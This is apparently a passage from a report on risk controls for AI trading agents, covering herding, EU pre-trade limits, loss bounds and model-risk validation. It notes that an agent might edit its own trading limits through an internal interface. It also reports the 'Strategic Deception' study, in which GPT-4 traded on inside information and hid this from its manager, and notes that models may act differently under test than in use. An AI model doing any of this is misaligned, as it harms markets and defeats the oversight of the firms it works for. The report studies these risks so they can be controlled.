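Agents can do harm together without learning anything about each other. The case that Foster and Sherman put to the SEC, in which many agents make the same trade at once, could arise under the example policy. Suppose fifty firms adopt it, and each firm's agent reacts to the same news by selling 40,000 shares. Each agent uses only a fifth of its position limit, but together they sell 2 million shares, a full day's volume, within seconds.

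The controls may make the problem worse. If the agents that normally offer to buy all reach their loss limits in the same minute, they all stop, as their policies require, and sellers have no buyers. H in the earlier formula depends on what everyone else is doing, so no firm can work out its chance of causing harm from its own policy and agent alone.

Markets already have this problem without AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes three recent cases in which similar traders amplified a price move. Hedge funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields by cutting their borrowing, and some contributed to a fall in AI-related shares in the same way after the US midterm elections. In South Korea, falling share prices led leveraged exchange-traded funds to sell. A fund that promises twice the market's daily return might have $100 million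 of investors' money and $200 million of shares. If the market falls 5%, it has $90 million of investors' money and $190 million of shares, so it has to sell $10 million of shares to get back to double. Every such fund has to sell on the same day to follow its published rule. The Committee found that spillovers to other markets were limited in all three cases.

The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI agents over the past two years. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole UK financial system, warned that "deep trading agents" might collude or worsen volatility, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, but he named herding as a possible risk, as Commons reported in *BOE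 Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. On 12 November 2026, Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall thought autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the fullest account of the problem that June in her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if they drift from their original goals. Breeden thinks the question is now both whether firms use models well and "whether the system can also observe and contain their resulting behaviours".

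In its November record, the Committee concentrates on agents that depart from what their developers and users intended, alone or in groups, and calls for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing. These measures would help with a faulty agent, but fifty agents that sell on the same news may all be doing what their owners want. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Committee's wider assessment that month also covered this case, and found that harm could arise even when each system pursues its intended objectives.

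### Market-wide stops and joint stress tests

Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Exchanges already halt trading after large price moves. A halt stops one agent's sale from triggering the next and gives people time to find out what is happening.

A halt also stops traders who would have bought, and traders who see one coming may rush to sell before it starts. When the market reopens, the same agents may react to the same prices and keep selling. Stopping only the AI agents would avoid some of this, but the exchange would have to know which orders come from them. India's order identifiers would make that easier. A halt aimed at "algorithms" would stop nearly everyone under ESMA's broad definition of the term. A halt triggered by price moves would also miss learned collusion, which makes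 prices move too little.

A joint stress test looks for the problem beforehand. The supervisor gives many firms the same imaginary shock, adds up the trades their agents would make, estimates the new price and sends it back to the firms for another round. Suppose that for every 1% fall in the price, fifty firms' agents together sell enough to push it down another 0.6%. A 2% shock then becomes

2% + 1.2% + 0.72% + … = 2% / (1 − 0.6) = 5%.

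A firm that tests its own agent alone sees only a fiftieth of that reaction. The 2% shock grows to about 2.02% in its test, so the firm would reasonably conclude that its agent is harmless. If the combined reaction were strong enough for each 1% fall to cause another 1% fall, the price would keep falling until new buyers arrived or someone stopped trading.

The Bank has run multi-round exercises of this kind with human participants, and Breeden wants AI to change how the Bank runs them. Earlier in the year, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the tests would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off. In Project Logos, the Bank, the Bundesbank and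 the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements place language-model agents in a simulated market to learn which design features cause herding.

The results will depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use. Firms are reluctant to hand over their strategies, and they change them often. Breeden also cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so an agent that sold gradually in the exercise might sell all at once in a real crash.

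Another idea in the speech is to build public goals into the agents' own objectives. A firm could, for example, penalise its agent for selling heavily into a falling market. A firm that did this alone would sell later than its rivals and at worse prices, so firms probably won't do it unless supervisors ask all of them to.

### Whether existing rules are enough

There is a strong case for leaving the rules unchanged for harm that one firm can cause by itself. EU law already requires firms to have controls against contributing to a disorderly market, whatever technology they use, and a supervisor could use that requirement to fault the example policy for most of the gaps in its table. Highly autonomous agents are also still rare. In an October 2026 survey of financial firms, including firms that don't trade, the Bank and the FCA found that 46% of respondents had agents that could act within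 set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter. Detailed rules written for today's agents might be out of date before many firms had to follow them.

These rules are harder to apply to harm that many firms cause together. Each of the fifty firms contributed to the fall, but each can truthfully say that its own sales would hardly have moved the price, so a supervisor would struggle to show that any one firm's controls were unsuitable. The Bank of England says existing frameworks may help as firms come to depend on the same AI providers. These frameworks include its regime for outside suppliers critical to the financial system, though the Bank says this regime would address only some of the risks. Breeden doubts that firms can keep a person involved in every action an agent takes, and says the rules were not designed with autonomous agents in mind.

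US regulators are at an earlier stage. The CFTC scheduled a public forum for 28 October 2026, with one session on how advanced AI may affect derivatives markets and another on whether and how its rules apply when autonomous agents trade on someone's behalf. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) notes that the agenda proposed no new rule.

Supervisors can use their existing powers to ask every firm which model, data and signals its agent relies on, and count how many give the same answer. If forty of fifty agents run on one company's model, those forty are the obvious candidates for a joint test. A firm can also add a row for this harm to its own table, with a cap on its agent's share of current market volume, an alert when the agent keeps trading in the direction of a sharp move, and a written plan for what the agent does when a halted market reopens.

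## Checking that the limits are set at the right levels

A reviewer judges the levels of the limits in the coverage table by working out how much damage the agent could do while staying within all of them, and then how much legitimate trading a tighter limit would stop.

### The five controls and the kill function

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five pre-trade controls, and Article 12 requires a kill function.

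| Control | Input | Check | Result | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Order price and a reference price | Is the price close enough to the reference? | Software blocks or cancels the order | The reference is out of date, or the agent's own trades move it |
| Maximum order value | Price times quantity | Is the value unusually large? | Software blocks the order | A wrong or missing price makes a huge order look small |
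| Maximum order volume | Number of shares | Is the quantity unusually large? | Software blocks the order | One number covers stocks that trade in very different amounts |
| Message limit | Count of new orders, changes and cancellations | Has the firm sent too many? | Software blocks further messages | The count leaves out changes, or the block traps orders that the firm wants to cancel |
| Repetition throttle | Number of times the strategy has run | Has it reached the preset number? | The strategy stops until a designated person re-enables it | A faulty strategy varies its orders, so the software doesn't count them as repeats |
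| Kill function | A decision to stop | Which unfilled orders come from the algorithm, trader or client concerned? | The firm cancels those orders | The agent keeps sending new ones |

The European Commission requires price collars to work both order by order and over a specified period, but the example policy's collar works only order by order. FIA recommends repeating the price and size checks whenever an agent modifies an order, because a modification can move an order from a sensible price to an absurd one.

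The limits on value and volume overlap. In the example policy, 10,000 shares at the top of the collar cost $525,000, so a separate value limit would add little. But if the firm applied the same 10,000-share limit to a stock priced at $2,000, one order could be worth $20 million. A new stock may have no limit set, in which case FIA recommends that the software treat the limit as zero and refuse every order in that stock.

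The example policy's rate limit counts only new orders, while RTS 6 also counts changes and cancellations. But FIA says a message throttle should never block cancellations. Blocking them is dangerous because it leaves bad orders in the market. Software can instead count cancellations but refuse only new orders and changes once the count is too high. This still limits cancellations, because an agent that can't place new orders soon has nothing left to cancel. The simulator built by Nandi and colleagues has a throttle of this kind. It refuses new orders once an account's cancellations in the past half hour exceed 90% of its accepted orders, but it always lets cancellations through.

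A repetition throttle suits a program that repeatedly runs the same routine. FIA wants the trading firm, not the broker or exchange, to set the number of repeats allowed, because the right number depends on the strategy. It's harder to say what counts as a repeat when a language model makes a fresh decision each time. Ten orders based on the same misread headline may all differ in size and price, so the throttle might not count them as repeats, but a cap on the total number of shares traded would still catch them.

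Article 12 requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order it has sent. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the firm must be able to withdraw all of its unfilled orders, or any subset, immediately with a single decision. It may use several switches and procedures to carry out that decision.

The kill switch that FIA describes also blocks new orders, though it may still allow those that reduce risk. Without that block, the example agent could send ten new orders within a tenth of a second of the cancellation. FIA also describes an exchange service that tries to cancel a firm's waiting orders if the connection drops. This helps when a failure in the firm's own network stops it from sending a kill command.

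### Hard blocks, soft blocks and parent orders

ESMA wants firms to write the limits behind their hard blocks into the algorithm's code where possible. A soft block should alert both the trader and the staff who monitor trading, and those staff should look for unusual activity if several soft blocks occur in a short time. Soft blocks are therefore useful even for an AI agent that could dismiss its own warnings, because the warnings also reach a person.

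ESMA accepts that a trading desk may set its own soft block levels, provided the firm trains the traders to do it. This seems reasonable, because the hard block still applies if the desk sets them badly.

ESMA's guidance on parent and child orders is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a fund wants 60,000 shares and the software should buy them in child orders of 2,000. Different faults call for different checks:

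| Fault | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| Someone enters 600,000 shares instead of 60,000 | Limit on the parent order |
| The software fails to split the order and sends all 60,000 shares at once | Limit on each child order |
| The software loses track of completed trades and keeps buying | Running total of the child orders, compared with the parent order |

The running total would stop the third fault at the 31st child order, but not the first fault, because the software would compare the total with the mistaken figure of 600,000.

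The example policy has neither a parent limit nor a running total. Its agent may decide for itself what to trade, in which case there is no parent order to check. The nearest substitute is a cap on the total number of shares it trades in a given period.

### The evidence behind a number

ESMA expects each firm's method for choosing its levels to consider at least six factors:

- the type of trading, such as making markets or carrying out clients' orders;
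- the possible effect of every signal on which the algorithm may act;
- the asset classes and instruments;
- the firm's overall risk tolerance;
- the trading venues;
- the price, liquidity and volatility of each instrument.

The type of trading mostly affects the balance between limits. A market maker changes its quotes constantly, so it may need a high message limit but only a low limit on order size. An algorithm that carries out a pension fund's instructions usually needs far fewer messages. The venue matters because a stock may trade 2 million shares a day on one exchange and 100,000 on another. An order for 2,000 shares is 0.1% of a day's volume on the first and 2% on the second.

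The factor on signals matters most for AI agents. ESMA wants firms to consider the full range of signals, and whether the technology that generates them is deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same signal. Suppose a model's forecasts normally lead to orders of 500 shares. If the firm bases its limit on those orders, it ignores the possibility of a forecast a hundred times too large, which a language model might produce on one run and not on the next. It is therefore safer to work out the possible damage without assuming anything about how the agent behaves.

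ESMA wants firms to consider how often each control triggers when they revise its level, but that count alone is hard to interpret. If a limit of 10,000 shares never triggered last year, the largest order may have been for 9,500 shares, or it may have been for 1,100, which would make the limit about nine times what the agent has needed. A firm should also record how close its orders came to each limit and whether the orders that a control stopped were mistakes.

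In ESMA's view, how often a firm should revise a limit depends on how quickly its inputs change. A limit based on a stock's liquidity will usually go out of date sooner than one based on the firm's capital.

US examiners have found similar problems. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that some brokers set unreasonable pre-trade capital and credit thresholds and failed to document why they were reasonable. If a broker doesn't record its reasons for a limit, the limit may still be a good one, but nobody can tell when those reasons stop applying.

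### The most that the example policy could lose

A simple formula gives an upper limit, or bound, on what an agent can lose through badly priced trades before the loss rule stops it:

loss ≤ orders per second × shares per order × collar × price × seconds until stopped.

The first two terms give the number of shares the agent can trade in a second. The collar multiplied by the price gives the most it can lose on each share, because it can buy no further above the reference price, and sell no further below it, than the collar allows. The last term is the time until the loss rule takes effect. For the example policy, this gives

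100 × 10,000 × 0.05 × $50 × 60 = $150 million.

The policy is supposed to stop trading at a loss of $250,000. But the agent can trade a million shares a second and lose up to $2.50 on each, so it could reach that limit in a tenth of a second and keep trading until the loss program next runs. By then it could have lost up to $150 million, 600 times the limit.

No real agent would lose $150 million this way. It would have to trade 60 million shares, or thirty days' volume, in a minute and alternate between buying and selling to stay within its position limit. The shares that other traders are offering to buy or sell near the current price, known as market depth, would run out well before the agent reached the policy's limits.

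If the agent stops only because there is nobody left to trade with, it has already done the damage to the market that its limits should have prevented, so this is a poor defence of the policy. The bound is useful because it shows that the limits on size and rate provide almost none of the protection.

The agent can also lose too much with far fewer trades. If it only buys, it reaches its position limit of 200,000 shares in 0.2 seconds. By then it may have overpaid by $2.50 a share, or $500,000 in total, which is twice the loss at which it should have stopped. The position limit then prevents further purchases, but the loss program may not run for almost another minute.

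### A collar that moves with the price

The bound assumes the reference price stays at $50. But under the example policy, the reference is the price of the last trade, which the agent's own trades can move.

Suppose the agent buys at the upper edge of the collar each time. The first trade, at $52.50, becomes the new reference, so the agent may pay up to $55.13 for the next share. After five trades the price is

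$50 × 1.05⁵ = $63.81,

a rise of 27.6%, although no order was more than 5% from the last trade. Five sales at the lower edge would take the price down 22.6%, to $38.69. At 100 orders a second, either sequence takes a twentieth of a second, and each order could be for a single share.

This can't happen in a busy market, because a buyer willing to pay $52.50 trades first with whoever is offering at $50.01. The price jumps to the edge of the collar only if there are no cheaper offers, which may happen in a thinly traded stock or after the agent's earlier orders have used them up. The exchange may also halt trading. But a collar tied to the last trade is weakest when the order book is nearly empty, which is when a price collar is most needed.

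RTS 6 requires a price collar that applies over a period of time, which would solve much of this problem. If the firm also blocked any order more than 5% from the price five minutes earlier, the agent could make the first trade but not the second. A reference price that the agent can't influence also works, and is easier to use in the bound.

### Tightening the example policy

The bound is a product, so halving any term halves the possible loss. Cutting some terms sacrifices less useful trading than cutting others, so it makes sense to start with those. Each figure in the table includes the changes above it.

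| Change | Bound | Useful trading that it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Check the loss every second instead of every 60 seconds | $2.5 million | None |
| Allow 5 orders a second instead of 100 | $125,000 | Rapid changes of quotes |
| Allow 2,000 shares an order instead of 10,000 | $25,000 | Little, because the agent can split larger orders |
| Allow prices within 1% of a fixed reference instead of 5% of the last trade | $5,000 | All trading once the market has moved by more than 1% |

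The first change removes more than 98% of the possible loss without blocking any orders. The firm should arguably have made it already, because the European Commission requires firms to monitor their market risk continuously and be able to calculate their exposure in real time.

After all four changes, the agent can lose at most 5 × 2,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $5,000 a second on badly priced trades. If the loss is just under $250,000 at one check, it can be at most about $5,000 over the limit at the next. This assumes the stop takes effect at once. If cancelling the waiting orders takes another two seconds, the agent may lose another $10,000.

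The agent could still trade 500,000 shares, a quarter of a day's volume, in the 50 seconds before its loss reached $250,000. The revised policy therefore adds a cap of 100,000 shares traded in any five minutes. The cap counts purchases and sales together, so it also limits a loop that alternates between them. At full speed the agent reaches the cap in ten seconds, having lost at most $50,000, and then has to wait.

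The words "in any five minutes" mean that the count must be rolling. If it restarted at 10:00 and again at 10:05, the agent could trade 100,000 shares just before 10:05 and another 100,000 just after.

The cap and the position limit should also count orders the agent has sent that haven't yet traded. RTS 6 requires firms to include every order in their pre-trade limits as soon as they send it, and FIA recommends the same for position limits. With that correction, an agent that only buys needs more than five minutes to reach 200,000 shares, instead of 0.2 seconds, which gives someone watching the monitoring screen time to stop it.

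The cap is still loose compared with the market's usual volume. A trading day of six and a half hours has 78 five-minute periods, so the whole market trades about 25,600 shares in an average period, and the cap is almost four times that. It would hardly ever interfere with useful trading, but an agent could stay within it and still move the price a long way. A tighter cap would protect other traders better. To choose one, the firm needs an estimate of how far the agent's trades move the price, which the formula doesn't provide.

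### Losses on shares the agent already holds

The bound covers only what the agent loses by trading at bad prices, not changes in the value of the shares it holds. If the agent owns 200,000 shares and the price falls by 10%, it loses $1 million without sending an order.

The loss rule doesn't help much here. It stops the agent from trading when the loss reaches $250,000, which happens once the price has fallen by 2.5%, but the agent still owns the shares and loses more money as the price falls further.

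The revised collar, meant to prevent bad trades, can also prevent the firm from getting out of its position. When the stock trades at $48.75, the agent can't sell at the market price even if someone switches it back on, because the collar blocks orders below $49.50. RTS 6 requires firms to have alternative arrangements for managing their orders and positions when a system is unavailable, and the policy should include a similar plan for this case. A named person could, for example, sell the shares gradually through a separate system with its own limits.

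A firm that wants to lose no more than $250,000 in a 10% fall has to limit the position itself. Each share would lose $5, so the agent could hold at most 50,000 shares, a quarter of the current limit. Whether the lower limit is worthwhile depends on how often the agent needs a larger position and whether a sudden 10% fall is realistic for this stock.

### False blocks

Tightening a limit increases the risk of false blocks, which are legitimate orders that the control rejects. Firms often base a limit on their own past orders. Suppose an agent sends 20,000 legitimate orders a day and the firm sets the size limit at their 99.9th percentile, the size that only one order in a thousand exceeds. The limit then produces 20 false blocks a day, or about 5,000 a year. If each one costs $50 in staff time and worse prices, this limit alone costs the firm $250,000 a year.

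The interruptions can also make the control less effective. If the agent sends one mistaken order a month, staff will see about 420 false blocks for each real error. They may start approving exceptions without reading them, as traders at Citigroup clicked through their warnings.

The number of false blocks a firm can accept depends on how it counts them. With δ = 0.05 in the earlier formula, a policy could block one useful day in twenty. If a single false block counts as losing the whole day, the limit can wrongly stop only about one order in 390,000. The firm would need about 195 days of trading to observe even ten orders above a limit that high. If the agent can resend a blocked order in smaller pieces, most days with a false block aren't lost, and a limit at the 99.9th percentile may be acceptable.

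A more basic weakness of a percentile is that it reflects what the agent usually does rather than what the market can absorb, so an agent that has always sent dangerously large orders will get a dangerously high limit. A better method is to look for a gap between the largest legitimate order and the smallest harmful one, and set the limit inside it. If the agent never needs more than 1,500 shares and orders start to disturb the price at 5,000, a limit of 2,000 stops every harmful order without blocking any useful ones.

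Sometimes no size limit can separate useful orders from harmful ones. For example, the agent may need to trade 8,000 shares when trading 5,000 at once would move the price. Splitting the trade into four orders of 2,000 doesn't help by itself, because at five orders a second the agent would send them all in less than a second. It has to spread them over several minutes, and a cap on how many shares it can trade in a given period can enforce that.

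False blocks can also increase the firm's risk. An agent that has just bought shares may try to sell a related contract to protect against a fall in their price, and blocking that sale leaves the firm exposed. A firm could exempt risk-reducing orders from the position limit, but should keep the limits on their size and price, since an agent can make a mistake when selling as easily as when buying.

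Firms will tend to notice the losses from false blocks more than the benefit of tight limits, because they bear those losses themselves, while much of the harm from a loose limit falls on other traders. A reviewer should therefore ask for the count of false blocks, and be suspicious if a firm calls a limit too tight without having counted them.

### Fixed and adaptive limits

A fixed limit is easy to check and hard to manipulate, but its effect changes with the market. A 2,000-share order is 0.1% of volume on a normal day and 1% on a quiet holiday when only 200,000 shares trade. The revised collar has the opposite problem and becomes too tight when prices move. Suppose the firm uses the previous day's closing price as the reference, and daily price changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5%. On about half of all days, the stock will close more than 1% from the reference,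 and by then the collar will be blocking every order at the market price.

An adaptive limit follows a formula that uses current market conditions. EU law already requires some adjustment of limits. The European Commission tells firms to adapt their market and credit risk limits as changes in price and liquidity alter the effect of their orders. Exchanges must be able to readjust the limits in their own controls automatically, under the rules reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*.

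FIA recommends that exchanges recalculate their price bands regularly, because a band can become too narrow in an illiquid product or a stressed market. But it says exchanges should not vary their message limits with market conditions, since traders need to know what the exchange expects of them. The same distinction makes sense for a firm's own limits, because the right price for an order changes all day, while the number of messages an agent needs to send changes much less.

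In the example, the firm could reset the reference every five minutes to the average market price over the previous five, excluding the agent's own trades. With the same volatility, a typical five-minute price change is about 0.17%, so a 1% collar would rarely block a sensible order. The reference could still drift, but by no more than 1% at each reset, so a rise of 27.6% would take about two hours instead of a twentieth of a second.

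The main danger of adaptive limits is that they can loosen at the wrong moment. Suppose the firm sets the collar at six times the recent five-minute volatility, which normally gives about 1%. If a faulty agent trades erratically and triples the volatility, the collar widens to 3%, so the agent has loosened its own limit. A data error can also loosen a limit. If the size limit is 0.1% of daily volume and the volume figure arrives with an extra zero, the limit rises from 2,000 shares to 20,000.

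A fixed ceiling limits both problems. The formula can then tighten a limit or loosen it up to the ceiling automatically, but only a person can loosen it further. The reviewer should calculate the loss bound using the loosest values the formula allows. If the collar can widen to 3%, the revised policy allows a loss of $15,000 a second instead of $5,000. If the firm can't accept the higher figure, the ceiling is too high, even if the formula rarely reaches it.

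Automatic tightening has drawbacks too. An agent whose size limit shrinks in a falling market takes longer to sell what it holds. If many firms use similar formulas, they will all cut their orders at once, just when sellers most need buyers. I would still accept this for most agents, because the firm can plan for a slow exit, but a market maker that accounts for much of a stock's trading may need a gentler formula.

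### Who may change a limit

FIA recommends that, whenever possible, authorised staff independent of trading set and amend position limits. ESMA requires risk and compliance to take part in any change to a hard block, which serves the same purpose. Neither arrangement works if changes take so long that traders look for a way around the controls, so the firm needs staff who can decide within minutes during trading hours.

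The firm can make limits easier to lower than to raise. A trader who thinks the market looks odd should be able to lower a limit alone and immediately, since the worst likely result is some lost business. Raising a limit should need approval from outside the desk, a written reason and an expiry date. With an expiry date, the price threshold that Citigroup raised during the pandemic would have returned to its old level unless someone had renewed the increase.

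The firm should also record changes made during the trading day. ACA Global's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* lists documenting these changes among the things US brokers should do. If traders ask for the same increase every week, the limit is probably too low for the work, or the agent is doing something that nobody approved.

An AI agent could also change a limit. FIA considers it useful for firms to manage limits through a programming interface as well as by hand, so that staff can update many of them quickly. An agent that can write code and reach the firm's internal systems might use the same interface, perhaps because it treats a blocked order as a technical fault to fix. The firm should keep the passwords and keys for that interface where the agent can't reach them, and have the software alert the risk function whenever a limit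 changes.

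## Reviewing the model that produces the orders

Whether a policy is adequate depends on the model behind the agent as well as on the limits, because the model determines how often the agent reaches them. Suppose the example agent has a one in four chance of disturbing the price whenever it trades its full cap of 100,000 shares in five minutes. If the tolerance is one harmful day in 1,000, the agent may reach the cap on at most one day in 250, since 1/250 × 1/4 = 1/1,000. If its model leads it to reach the cap on one day in 20, the firm has to lower the cap until reaching it disturbs the price only one time in 50.

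The firm's own losses depend on the model in the same way. The revised policy stops trading at a loss of about $250,000. Without breaking a rule, a model that reaches this limit on one day in ten costs the firm $6.25 million a year, compared with about $125,000 for a model that reaches it on one day in 500.

Model risk is the potential for loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Bank supervisors have the most developed method for examining it, called validation. The current American version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2.

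### What validation asks of a trading model

Validation under SR 26-2 consists of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which should continue throughout a model's life.

To judge conceptual soundness, a reviewer examines the model's assumptions, its data, the developers' judgments and the tests they ran. For a trading model, the main question is why its signal should predict prices. Suppose the example agent buys when the stock falls well below its recent average, because such falls often come from one large seller and soon reverse. That reasoning fails when the fall comes from real news, and the agent then keeps buying as the price drops until it reaches its position limit. A reviewer can therefore tell, before looking at any results, that the agent will probably hold its largest position on its worst days. A reviewer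 also asks for a written rationale, a list of conditions in which it fails, and a comparison with a simpler model. The Federal Reserve accepts that theory is hard to evaluate for some models, and suggests using measures of interpretability or comparisons with other models instead.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, which takes a lot of data. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return in excess of a safe investment's, divided by the volatility of its returns. Over a single year, luck typically moves the ratio up or down by about 1, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs about four years of results before a reviewer can confidently distinguish it from a worthless one. Picking the best of many strategies makes this harder. If a firm tries 100 unrelated, worthless strategies on the same year of data, the best will show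 a ratio of about 2.5 on average. The reviewer should therefore ask how many versions the developers tried. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for that number, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, found that the studies it reviewed don't report it.

A good average can also hide the errors that matter most for adequacy. In *PortBench*, one of the benchmarks in the survey, models that followed every rule still had large falls in portfolio value under stress. A reviewer should examine the largest errors separately and check what the limits would have allowed the agent to do on those days.

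If the agent sizes its trades by its own confidence, the reviewer should also compare that confidence with the results. Suppose each bet either wins or loses an amount equal to the stake, and the agent is right 60% of the time but believes it is right 90% of the time. If it follows the Kelly rule, a standard rule for long-run growth, it stakes a share 2p − 1 of its capital, where p is its estimated chance of winning. It therefore stakes 80% instead of 20%. Over many bets, its capital shrinks by about a quarter per bet, whereas the smaller stake would have produced growth of about 2% per bet. In *KalshiBench*, a test on prediction-market questions, every language model tested was overconfident, and extra reasoning made this worse. Ren and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether such overconfidence causes agents to lose money through the size of their positions.

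Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when markets, products or clients change. It can be slow to detect a failure. If a signal that was right on 55% of trades becomes worthless, the firm needs about 600 trades, or about three months at ten trades a day, to have a good chance of noticing. Until then, only the limits contain the damage. The evidence to ask for is the performance thresholds that the firm set beforehand and a record of what staff did when the model crossed one.

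Effective challenge is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Two Sigma shows why standing matters, because its employees recognised the vulnerabilities in its models but the firm took more than four years to address them. The best evidence of effective challenge is probably a list of models that reviewers have rejected, restricted or sent back. If reviewers have approved every model, that could be because the developers are excellent or because the reviewers have no influence.

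### The American guidance and what it leaves out

The Federal Reserve issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026 together with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, which had set the American approach since April 2011. The new guidance is risk-based and says a bank should review more material models more rigorously. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and on how much business relies on its output.

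The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. It isn't addressed to trading firms that aren't banks, but they can borrow the method. Non-compliance alone doesn't bring supervisory criticism, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this disclaimer among the key changes from SR 11-7. The regulators can still act if poor model risk management leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

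SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This leaves out simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A trading agent may combine parts on both sides of these lines:

| Part of the agent | What it does | Under SR 26-2 |
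|---|---|---|
| Statistical signal | Forecasts the next hour's price change | Covered |
| Language model | Reads the news and decides whether to act on the forecast | Excluded as generative AI |
| Fixed limit | Blocks orders above 2,000 shares | Excluded as rule-based software |
| Adaptive limit | Sets the price collar from recent volatility | Unclear: covered if statistical theory underlies the formula, excluded if it is simple arithmetic |

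The guidance doesn't explain how to treat the combination. A bank might regard the whole agent as agentic AI and leave out even the signal. Or it might validate only the signal, which could be seriously misleading. Suppose the signal makes 1,000 forecasts and 550 are right, so it passes. The language model then rejects 400 of them, including 300 that were right. The agent trades on the other 600, of which only 250, or 42%, are right. To catch this, the reviewer has to test the agent's final orders, whichever parts the guidance covers.

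Even the fixed limits may depend on a model. The firm chooses its cap on shares traded by estimating how its own trading affects the price. The estimation method may well meet the guidance's definition of a model, even though the code that enforces the cap does not, and an error in the estimate would make the cap too high or too low.

The excluded parts are still subject to oversight. The Federal Reserve says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. By June 2026, regulators had also begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). But SR 26-2 gives banks and examiners little help in deciding what evidence about a language model would be enough.

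The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally, and particularly on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still called the request "planned". The request doesn't appear to have come out by early December 2026.

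In the meantime, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, introduced a framework for the agency's examiners to evaluate banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework covers market activities and applies mainly to the generative and agentic AI that the April guidance excludes. It suggests ranking a system by the consequences of failure, the decisions handed over to it and the degree of human oversight, not by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could therefore rank above a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. This ranking suits trading well, since Knight Capital's router was also unsophisticated.

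The framework gives examiners questions to ask. It doesn't set requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out, so a bank doesn't break a rule by answering them badly.

### The British and Canadian approaches

UK and Canadian supervisors include AI in their general principles for models. In the UK, the PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23 applies to banks. In Canada, Guideline E-23 comes from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers. Ren and colleagues give the current dates and scope of both.

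| | SR 26-2 (US) | SS1/23 (UK) | E-23 (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Issued 17 April 2026 | In force since 17 May 2024; amended 23 April 2026 | Published September 2025; takes effect May 2027 |
| Models covered | Complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory | All models that inform business decisions | Models that inform business decisions |
| AI | Covers other AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI | Includes AI and machine learning | Includes AI and machine learning |
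| What sets the depth of review | Materiality: purpose and exposure | Materiality and complexity | A risk rating based on the model's vulnerabilities and impact |

A UK bank would therefore struggle to argue that the principles do not cover the language model in its trading agent, though it may still be unsure how to apply them. Breeden describes them as "technology-agnostic", with some factors included deliberately for AI, and said in April 2026 that the Bank of England intended to build on them that year. In October 2025, the PRA discussed AI with chief risk officers from some of its largest firms, including how to explain models, validate them independently and avoid overfitting (fitting a model to chance patterns in past data).

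All three approaches rely on rating how much a model matters, but an agent's rating can become too low when its behavior changes. A firm might give an agent a low rating because it trades one stock in small sizes. After a change to its prompt, the agent might trade ten times as often or begin using a new data source. Ren and colleagues propose basing the rating on what the agent does: the tools it uses, the data it reads, how often it acts, how large its orders are and how often people override it. None of the studies they reviewed rates an agent this way.

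### The assumptions that language-model agents break

According to Ren and colleagues, existing rules for algorithms and models assume three things. The first is that somebody has written down the logic behind a decision, so a reviewer can inspect it. The second is that the system's state is the firm's record of its positions, which staff check every day. The third is that a validated version keeps giving the same answer to the same inputs until the firm makes a controlled change.

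A language model can give a reason for every trade, but the reason may be false. *Strategic Deception*, one of the experiments in the survey, gave GPT-4 the role of a trader, put it under pressure and passed it inside information. In most runs GPT-4 traded on that information, and it usually concealed this in its reports to its manager. Other tests found that models' accounts of which inputs had mattered did not match what drove their answers. A reviewer can learn more by changing one input at a time and seeing how the orders change. *Fin-Bias*, for example, put fake analyst ratings into reports and found that models largely copied them.

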